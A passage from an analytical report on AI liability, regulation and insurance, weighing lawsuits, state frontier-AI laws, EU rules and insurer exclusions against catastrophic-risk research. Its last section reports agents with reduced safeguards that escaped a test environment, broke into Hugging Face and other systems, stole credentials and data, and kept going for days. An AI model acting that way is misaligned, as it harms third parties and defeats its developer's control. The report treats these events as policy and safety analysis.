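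A class action also let hundreds of thousands of owners sue together. Defamation claims aren't combined this way because each false statement is about a different person and harms them differently. More suits are filed where more money can be won. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) listed 113 copyright suits in May 2026, while The Volokh Conspiracy counted nine libel claims a few weeks later.

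The settlement only partly supports premise 1. The harm was attributable, because a court could establish which files Anthropic had downloaded. But it was not a product harm, because the claim was about how the company had obtained its training data. The authors would have had the same complaint if Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had never reproduced a sentence of their books. A firm can avoid a similar claim by buying the books, which takes money and lawyers but doesn't make the model's answers safer or help keep a more capable model under control.

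The largest payment on record shows that enough ordinary, traceable wrongs can threaten a company's existence, but it is weak evidence that liability steers safety researchers toward product harms.

### Suicide, delusion and medical advice

Claims for bodily and psychological injury have become more serious faster than other claims. In January 2026, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, settled an early and prominent case over a Florida teenager's suicide. Most of the later suits are against OpenAI.

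In California, a San Francisco judge is handling many of these suits together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The claimants argue that OpenAI designed a defective product, particularly GPT-4o, and released it negligently and deceptively. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings such suits, describes one on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot persuaded him that life was suffering.

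A couple suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A mother's June 2026 suit blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).

The likely cost of these cases is harder to estimate than that of a copyright claim. The conversations are on record, as in *Walters*, and no court will dismiss a death as a trivial loss. Causation is difficult to prove, because a jury has to decide whether the person would have died anyway. The claimants describe long exchanges in which the system became part of someone's life, and OpenAI can point to everything else that was happening in that person's life. No verdict yet shows how juries will decide.

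State governments can sue on different legal grounds. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and made children dependent on it. The state relies mainly on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with public health or safety, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

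Florida's attorney general threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 wilful violations could bring penalties of up to $1 billion. The state says that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, tens of thousands of them under 13. It is unclear how many violations a court would count.

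Florida values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, nearly three times the figure Trout used in 2025. A judgment of several billion dollars would therefore hurt the company but not come close to bankrupting it.

### Thirteen complaints in two days

Claimants filed 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists them all, providing a convenient sample of what lawyers think is worth pursuing.

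Eight of the suits came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe, especially for children, when they were not. The harms they describe are mostly physical or could lead to physical injury, such as encouraging suicide or violence, feeding delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also mention bad tax advice and damage to users' critical thinking. A second accusation, prominent in Montana's suit, is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

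The five private suits are narrower. The Habib family sued over a suicide. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works each allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. James Gates sued over harm from OpenAI's products. A mother brought a proposed class action over the data OpenAI gathered from her two children.

All 13 therefore centre on harm or loss of privacy that users have already suffered, as expected from premise 1. None centres on defamation, though it is the usual textbook case. The state suits depart most from the premise because the states also complain about "rogue" agents, and Iowa's suit has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of them.

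The sample contains only about three independent decisions to sue, all against the same company. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four of the private suits, having already brought a dozen against OpenAI.

Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the states' accusations repeat those that states made against Meta over social media, which ended in a large settlement in August 2026. Lawyers tend to reuse theories that have worked before, and they have one for products that keep children hooked but no comparable precedent for a firm that neglects the risk of an engineered epidemic.

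### Laws on catastrophic risk

Counting lawsuits can't settle premise 1, because no AI catastrophe has yet given anyone a reason to sue. A disaster with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, like the one in the earlier example, would lead to no lawsuits in 999 years out of 1,000, so we should expect to find none whether or not firms worry about the risk.

Fines for neglecting safety duties are more informative, and they don't require an injury. Three American states and the EU now have laws that allow such fines against the largest AI developers.

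California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

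New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It will require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds a yearly independent outside audit from 2028, making Illinois the first state to require one, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither state could have fined anyone under these laws by December 2026.

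The penalties in California and New York are tiny for firms of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than one part in 800,000 of the value of a company worth $850 billion. At the rate Anthropic paid authors, it would pay for about 320 books. A firm might commit several violations, and it would dislike the publicity, but it could ignore the fines themselves as an expense.

The laws in all three states mostly require developers to publish and report information and, in Illinois, to be audited. A developer could comply fully without paying for any research into how to align more capable systems. California comes closer to requiring such research, because a firm that breaks its own published plan breaks the law, so the state can enforce any research commitment in the plan. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the firm to promise less.

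The EU's AI Act goes further by placing extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models using state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Mitigating these risks takes more than paperwork, but a duty to use state-of-the-art methods mainly spreads existing methods, as negligence law does.

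The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue could owe $3 billion, twice Anthropic's settlement. If the Commission regularly fined firms anything close to that for neglecting catastrophic risk, premise 1 would be false in Europe.

It is much too early to expect that. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaking them only in August 2026. Maximum fines can also be a poor guide to actual ones. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but its one final decision about ChatGPT's launch, in Italy, imposed a fine of €15 million, which was later overturned because the wrong national regulator had issued it. The AI Act avoids that problem because the Commission enforces these duties itself.

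### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, once each member state has put it into national law.

People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data that they did not use for work. They cannot claim for a breach of privacy alone or for a purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim. If an AI system disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could not recover its lost income, but a patient injured by the shutdown could claim for the injury.

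This range of damage does not fit the claim that liability steers firms toward product harms rather than catastrophic risk. The directive does not cover the defamed accountant's harm, but it would cover the deaths in a catastrophe as fully as a single death. The old rules also let a country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defects, at no less than €70 million. The new rules don't allow such a cap.

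Some of the changes also make AI harms easier to prove. A court can order a firm to disclose evidence and, if the firm refuses, presume the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely. This partly addresses Kierans and colleagues' concern about how little developers disclose.

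A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defense matters more for research than anything above. It applies by default, though countries can restrict it. A developer might owe nothing for a disaster caused by a model that hid its intentions during testing, if no known method could have detected the deception. The defense therefore removes much of the incentive that strict liability gives firms to develop new precautions. A firm that invented a way to detect the deception would even lose the defense for its own later products.

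### Shields against liability for mass harm

Some lawmakers want to reduce liability for catastrophes. SB 3444, an Illinois bill, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, that July.

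A law like SB 3444 would write premise 1 into statute. A careless developer could owe damages for causing one death but nothing for causing 100. The developer would still have to avoid recklessness, which would probably deter it from ignoring a danger its own staff had identified, but it would have less reason to look for dangers nobody had identified yet.

At least one proposed liability shield would cover product harms, not just catastrophes. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes using their systems. In return, developers would have to publish details of how the systems work. The immunity would reduce legal pressure over false answers, where the pressure is greatest according to the claim this report examines.

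### The sums compared

Lawsuits filed against AI firms are a better measure of the attention the firms attract than of what they can expect to pay. Claimants choose how much to demand at first, a state may sue partly to make a political point, and most of these cases have not reached a verdict. Some costs are also not public. Meta did not disclose what it paid Starbuck, if anything, and no firm publishes its spending on lawyers.

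The gap in the United States is large, even with a wide allowance for error. Anthropic's settlement was 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of S.B. 53. If we exclude that settlement because it concerned pirated books, the evidence is weaker and depends heavily on injury suits and state suits that courts have yet to decide. In the EU, the maximum fine for neglecting catastrophic risk is already higher than anything an AI firm has paid over a product, so whether premise 1 holds there will depend on how the Commission uses its power to fine.

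| Claim or duty | Sum | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation: *Walters v. OpenAI* | Nothing paid | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Defamation: Wolf River's suit against Google | $110 million to $210 million claimed | Returned to Minnesota's courts in January |
| Privacy: Italy's fine on OpenAI | €15 million | Annulled in March |
| Copyright: *Bartz v. Anthropic* | $1.5 billion | Final approval of settlement in July |
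| Injury and deception: Florida's suit against OpenAI | Penalties in the billions threatened | Filed in June |
| Catastrophic risk: California's S.B. 53 | At most $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| Catastrophic risk: New York's RAISE Act | At most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Systemic risk: EU AI Act | At most 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to impose fines since August |

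## What insurers cover and what they exclude

A lawsuit over a catastrophe can begin only after it happens, but an insurer charges premiums every year. An insurer that covered AI developers against catastrophes and understood the risk could charge them for it in advance, and charge less when a developer made a catastrophe less likely. Such insurance would count heavily against premise 1. In 2026, however, many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and the cover that OpenAI and Anthropic held was small compared with the losses they might cause.

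### How a premium could reward safety

The oldest method is to charge safer customers less. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes as its model Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurers rewarded safer building and penalised recklessness. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

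Insurers sometimes go further and pay for safety knowledge that everyone can use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include staff of AIUC, insurers, brokers and AI developers, gives two examples. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. The Closed Claims Project pooled data on medical malpractice claims and drew best practices from them, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. In both cases insurers or their data helped to supply a public good, and alignment research lacks this kind of support.

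In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI objects to the draft's suggestion that insurance could make AI companies bear their costs without liability. A firm that nobody can sue doesn't need liability insurance, and insurers charge only for claims they expect to pay. So if courts would rarely hold a developer liable for some kind of disaster, the premium will be proportionally too low.

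### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer can price a risk most easily when it has a record of past losses, its customers' losses are largely independent of one another, and it knows the maximum it could have to pay.

The earlier example of a research programme shows why the record matters. If the firm's chatbot harms 1,000 people a year and the research halves that number, the insurer will see far fewer claims the next year and can lower the premium. If the research instead halves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster, the chance of ten years without a disaster rises only from 99.0% to 99.5%. The insurer could learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the research worked, so it would have to judge the research itself.

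The amount an insurer must keep in reserve depends on whether its customers' losses are independent. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same AI model and a single defect would harm them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

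A mistake by one AI provider could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers cannot afford to pay if one provider's mistake becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic plan to use investor funds to settle multibillion dollar lawsuits*.

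An insurer can always cap its losses by putting a limit in the policy, even if the potential harm has no obvious limit. But this also limits the insurer's financial incentive to prevent harm. If it will pay at most $300 million, it loses no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $300 million accident.

Data breaches come closest to meeting the three conditions because companies have suffered many of them, the cost of notifying customers and hiring investigators is fairly predictable, and most breaches hit one company at a time. False answers meet the conditions less well. Each one usually does limited harm, but insurers have little history to go on. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" from AI (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A single fault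 can also lead to many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods, resulting in thousands of identical claims.

Catastrophic loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's instructions and the developer does not stop it in time, meets none of the three conditions. No such catastrophe has happened, copies of one model could fail in the same way at the same time, and nobody can say how large the damage might be.

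Rapid progress in AI makes even the small harms harder to price. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Last year's claims therefore came from much less capable agents. They suggest that insurers base prices partly on performance tests, much as cyber insurers use penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a customer's systems.

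Basing premiums on test scores seems promising for common errors. An insurer can test how often a customer-service agent invents a refund policy, then use a year of claims to check whether agents with good scores cost less to insure. It could also test an agent for signs that it evades control, but it would have no loss data for converting the score into a probability of disaster.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

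Many American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, damage to other people's property, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Most of these policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. Insurers collected no premium for the AI risk and offered no discount for reducing it.

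In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most of these insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its definition is broad. As Lyons explains, it takes in any machine-learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out the three forms:

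| Form | Harm from generative AI that the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

It is unclear how many insurers use these forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, who helped write them, did not know as of July 2026. By November, more than 60 insurance groups had applied to use AI exclusions of some kind, though not all had started using them, according to *Viewpoint* (Phillips 2026). A think-tank report in September found that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI (Rosanes 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The applications are therefore better evidence that insurers were worried than that their customers had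 lost coverage.

Some insurers may charge for the risk instead of excluding it. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that she expected insurers to adopt some form of exclusion quickly, but that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive now that AI is part of so many business operations. Marsh opposes broad exclusions, and one of its executives argued that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss, which would lead to disputes and gaps in cover. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is mainly concerned that businesses without cover will put off using AI.

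The ISO forms exclude harm involving generative AI regardless of its size, so they do not leave product harms better covered than catastrophes. One form, CG 40 48, targets the category of harm that includes defamation. A company whose insurer adopts the broadest form pays no premium for these risks, so reducing them cannot lower its premium.

A company remains liable for harms its insurer excludes. It must now pay smaller claims itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them than it had when the insurer paid. A catastrophe would ruin it with or without the policy, so the exclusion barely changes its incentive to prevent one. The stronger incentive to prevent smaller harms comes from the courts and the company's limited assets, and insurance had weakened it by covering those claims.

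General liability policies also mostly insure companies that use AI, while catastrophic-risk research takes place largely at the few companies that develop it. A discount for careful use might persuade a bank to have an employee check its chatbot's answers, but it would not lead developers to fund alignment research unless insurers also charged less for using safer models. Developers might then compete to have their models rated safer. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on the AI system's specifications, which could have this effect. But they also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise from a failure at the model provider, because so many customers would claim at once. That advice makes sense for an insurer, but it means that premiums would not reward developers for preventing the largest failures.

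### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through Aon, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025). Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors, and 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout considers the approximate limit of commercial insurance.

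OpenAI also considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can ensure that money is available for claims. But the firm pays those claims with its own money, so no outsider has a reason to inspect the firm or refuse to cover it.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of that settlement. The company paid part of it from its own resources, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* also reports. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Such contracts can move a loss back to the developer when a customer has no insurance for it.

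In its *S-1*, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, Anthropic warned investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. The warning would be weak evidence by itself, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. But Kalinich, whose firm earns money by arranging cover, had also said that the industry lacked enough capacity for model providers.

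The start-ups AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch compete to help insurers price AI risk and to offer dedicated cover, according to an AIUC employee's post for the Institute for Law & AI. The new policies mention AI explicitly, so the insurer at least has to consider how to price the risk. Trout and colleagues describe this cover as inconsistent and at an early stage. They think coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data, standards and disaster models.

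For the catastrophic risks of loss of control, AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and the collapse of critical infrastructure, they propose arrangements outside the ordinary insurance market. These include catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a dedicated mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI cover, and Schwarcz and Wolff see it as a warning. They doubt that holding developers liable for harm, and insuring them against that liability, is the best way to make AI safe.

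The early American cyber insurance market focused on data breaches. From 2003, states began to require companies to notify people whose personal data had leaked, and insurers sold policies that paid for the notices, the investigators and the lawyers. These costs were attributable and fairly easy to estimate. Insurers later expanded beyond breaches to cover ransom payments and lost income.

Insurers were much less willing to cover a failure that hit many policyholders at once. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and some insurers refused to pay for the damage, calling it an act of war. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. The premiums for these policies give policyholders no reason to prepare for the excluded attacks.

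Insurers did reward some good practices. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, so that users must confirm a login with something besides a password. It is harder to tell how much this reduced losses, because software companies and governments were promoting the same measure and attackers changed their methods in response.

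Insurance can also create bad incentives. Trout acknowledges that insurers in various industries have underpriced risk to win customers, and have encouraged policyholders to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. Hiding information would be especially harmful in AI, because developers need to learn from each other's near misses.

When insurers began asking for multi-factor authentication, they helped spread a precaution that already existed and was easy to check. Negligence law also spreads known precautions. An insurer could likewise ask whether an AI developer restricts access to its models or monitors its agents. It would gain nothing by requiring developers to solve an open problem in alignment, because nobody could comply yet.

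### Trout's case for insuring catastrophes

Trout thinks insurers could do much better with AI. He works for AIUC but says the company did not fund the paper, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

Trout argues that insurers can help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties, because competition already pushes firms to prevent product accidents and managers are most prone to overconfidence about such catastrophes. Trout would like a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the few major developers for the catastrophes that policies usually exclude.

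Such an insurer might fund alignment research. A discovery that made every developer safer would reduce the insurer's expected losses on every policy, so the insurer would benefit from the same spillovers that discourage individual developers from funding the research. This is the only arrangement considered so far that addresses both causes of the research shortage, but Trout does not expect it to emerge without a law requiring catastrophe cover.

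Trout's paper includes case studies of how insurers have priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. The nuclear case is the most favorable to the argument. American insurers pool their capital to cover reactors and send engineers to inspect the plants. But this private cover comes to about $500 million a site, and federal law makes reactor owners share the cost of a larger accident, up to a cap.

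Insurers have been less dependable with terrorism and pandemics. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that construction projects stalled and aircraft stayed on the ground. The US government then agreed to share future losses. Many American insurers excluded viruses from their property policies in 2006, after the SARS outbreak, and relied on those exclusions in 2020 to reject claims from businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

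These cases suggest that private insurers will cover a catastrophe up to a modest limit, often with government backing. They are weaker evidence that insurers make catastrophes less likely. A restaurant cannot affect whether a pandemic begins, so its premium could not have prevented one. AI developers are more like reactor owners, since they are few and control the source of the danger. But nuclear engineers know fairly well what makes a reactor safe, and an inspector at an AI company would have no comparable checklist for systems more capable than today's.

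### The effect on a research budget

The earlier example can show how much a policy's details matter. In it, a firm worth $100 billion can spend $28 million a year to halve either its false statements or its risk of a trillion-dollar disaster. The table adds insurance that covers both harms, leaving out deductibles and the insurer's own costs.

| Insurance | Yearly saving from halving false statements | Yearly saving from halving the disaster risk |
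|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $25 million |
| Up to $300 million, priced by the firm's size | Nothing | $25 million |
| Up to $300 million, priced by risk | $30 million | $25.075 million |
| Up to $20 billion, priced by risk | $30 million | $30 million |

In the second row, the insurer pays for the false statements and charges the same premium however many there are, so the firm loses its reason to prevent them, which is a simple case of moral hazard. The disaster column doesn't change, because the disaster would cost the firm everything it owns even if the insurer paid $300 million toward the damages.

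If the insurer sets premiums according to risk, the firm regains its incentive to prevent false statements, but its incentive to prevent the disaster grows by only $75,000 a year. The insurer has a one in 2,000 chance each year of paying out $300 million for the disaster, an expected cost of $150,000 a year, and the research halves that. With $20 billion of cover, the same calculation adds $5 million a year, which is enough to change the firm's decision. But the disaster part of that premium would start at $10 million a year, and, as in Shavell's model, the firm would have little reason to buy such cover unless the law required it. The insurer would also have to recognise that the research had halved the risk, which no record of past losses could show.

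Public information about 2026 places AI firms somewhere between the first two rows. Silent policies don't reward firms for safety, exclusions leave them with the losses, and the known cover is too small to change how they treat a disaster. Premiums were therefore too loosely tied to safety work to steer research toward either product harms or catastrophic risk, and they add little support to premise 1. That could change if insurers get better at measuring common errors but keep their limits in the hundreds of millions. Firms would then move to the third row, where premiums reward work on product harms and almost nothing else.

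## Lawsuits over loss of control and broken safety promises

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nine states and a nonprofit have since sued OpenAI partly or wholly over its control of such agents. These suits are the strongest evidence against premise 1. The agents ran mainly on a research model that no customer could use, and the states are worried about a loss of control rather than a faulty answer.

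### The attack and the damage

OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack. Some agents got stuck on hard test problems and searched other companies' systems for the answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One agent also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company.

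The damage was modest and typical of a data breach. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The cause was more alarming than the damage. The agents acted against the purpose of their tasks, cooperated without permission and kept going for days before OpenAI stopped them. The attack was a near miss, because the same failure might have injured people if the answers had seemed to be on a hospital's network. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that current models make loss of control possible.

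The intrusion could also be traced to OpenAI, though not immediately. When Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day and then told Hugging Face. California, however, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI's records and its public admission on 21 July made the case much easier to bring than one against a developer that had kept poorer records or stayed quiet.

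### From a letter to a lawsuit

The legal response began on 3 August, less than two weeks after that admission, when Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in writing to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show such testing was safe. They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month.

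In late September a public interest law nonprofit sued in a California state court, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The eight states that sued on 14 October mostly complained about harm to ChatGPT's users, but also cited OpenAI's admissions about the attack. Iowa went furthest, adding a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

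California's suit, filed on 16 November, is the first by a state to centre on the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

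The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were. An agent that briefly reached a public website and one that broke into a company could each count as one loss of control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the July attack as the most severe activity of this kind the company has found.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the attack and to stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point has some support, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organisations during tests (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls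 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). These disclosures may show how common the problem is, but they do not answer the allegation that OpenAI was careless.

### What California could win

Hugging Face, the company with the most obvious losses, is not among these claimants. An ordinary negligence suit for its costs would probably have been small and might not have worried a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. California's suit is potentially more serious because the state relies on laws that don't require it to add up a victim's losses.

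One of these is the law of public nuisance, which Florida is also using against OpenAI. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. The usual remedy for a public nuisance is *abatement*, an order to end the danger, which is much closer to regulating a risk than to compensating an injury. If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change its testing because of what its agents might do next, even though July's damage was limited.

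The other is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments took place under strict control, when it had failed to follow its own policies. The state wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

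As in Florida's suit, the total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, and $5 billion if it instead counted each of a million misled Californians. The order to change testing could matter more than either sum, because delays hurt a company racing its competitors.

The title of California's complaint cites these general laws rather than S.B. 53, the state's statute on catastrophic AI risk. One possible reason is that S.B. 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The statute has a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The older general laws may therefore suit a near miss better than S.B.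 53 does.

Even so, a court order, like negligence law, would mostly lead to wider use of existing safeguards, such as stronger isolation and closer monitoring. A victory for California might therefore add little to alignment research.

### Suing over a broken promise

Deception law bears more directly on research funding. A state generally has to show that a company misled people about something that mattered to them, but not that its AI injured anyone. A company could therefore face a penalty for a false promise about preventing catastrophes even if no catastrophe has occurred.

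Bernard and Hendrix report that the false assurances alleged in the eight states' October suits include an unfulfilled pledge by OpenAI to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states presumably mean OpenAI's July 2023 announcement that, over the next four years, it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024.

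This is the only legal claim described so far in which the alleged wrong includes a shortage of alignment research. It would not be easy to win. OpenAI can argue that it still has time, since the four years end in July 2027. A broken promise usually counts as deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or continued to advertise it after abandoning it. A court may also doubt that a parent choosing a chatbot for a child cared how much computing power went to research on superintelligence.

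If the states win anyway, a company could avoid the next suit by keeping its pledges or by not making any. To see when it would choose each, suppose a pledge to fund research brings a firm $50 million in goodwill from recruits, customers and regulators, and breaking it would cost an expected $60 million in court.

| Cost of keeping the pledge | What the firm does with no risk of a suit | What it does if breaking the pledge costs $60 million |
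|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Makes the pledge and breaks it | Makes the pledge and keeps it |
| $80 million | Makes the pledge and breaks it | Makes no pledge |

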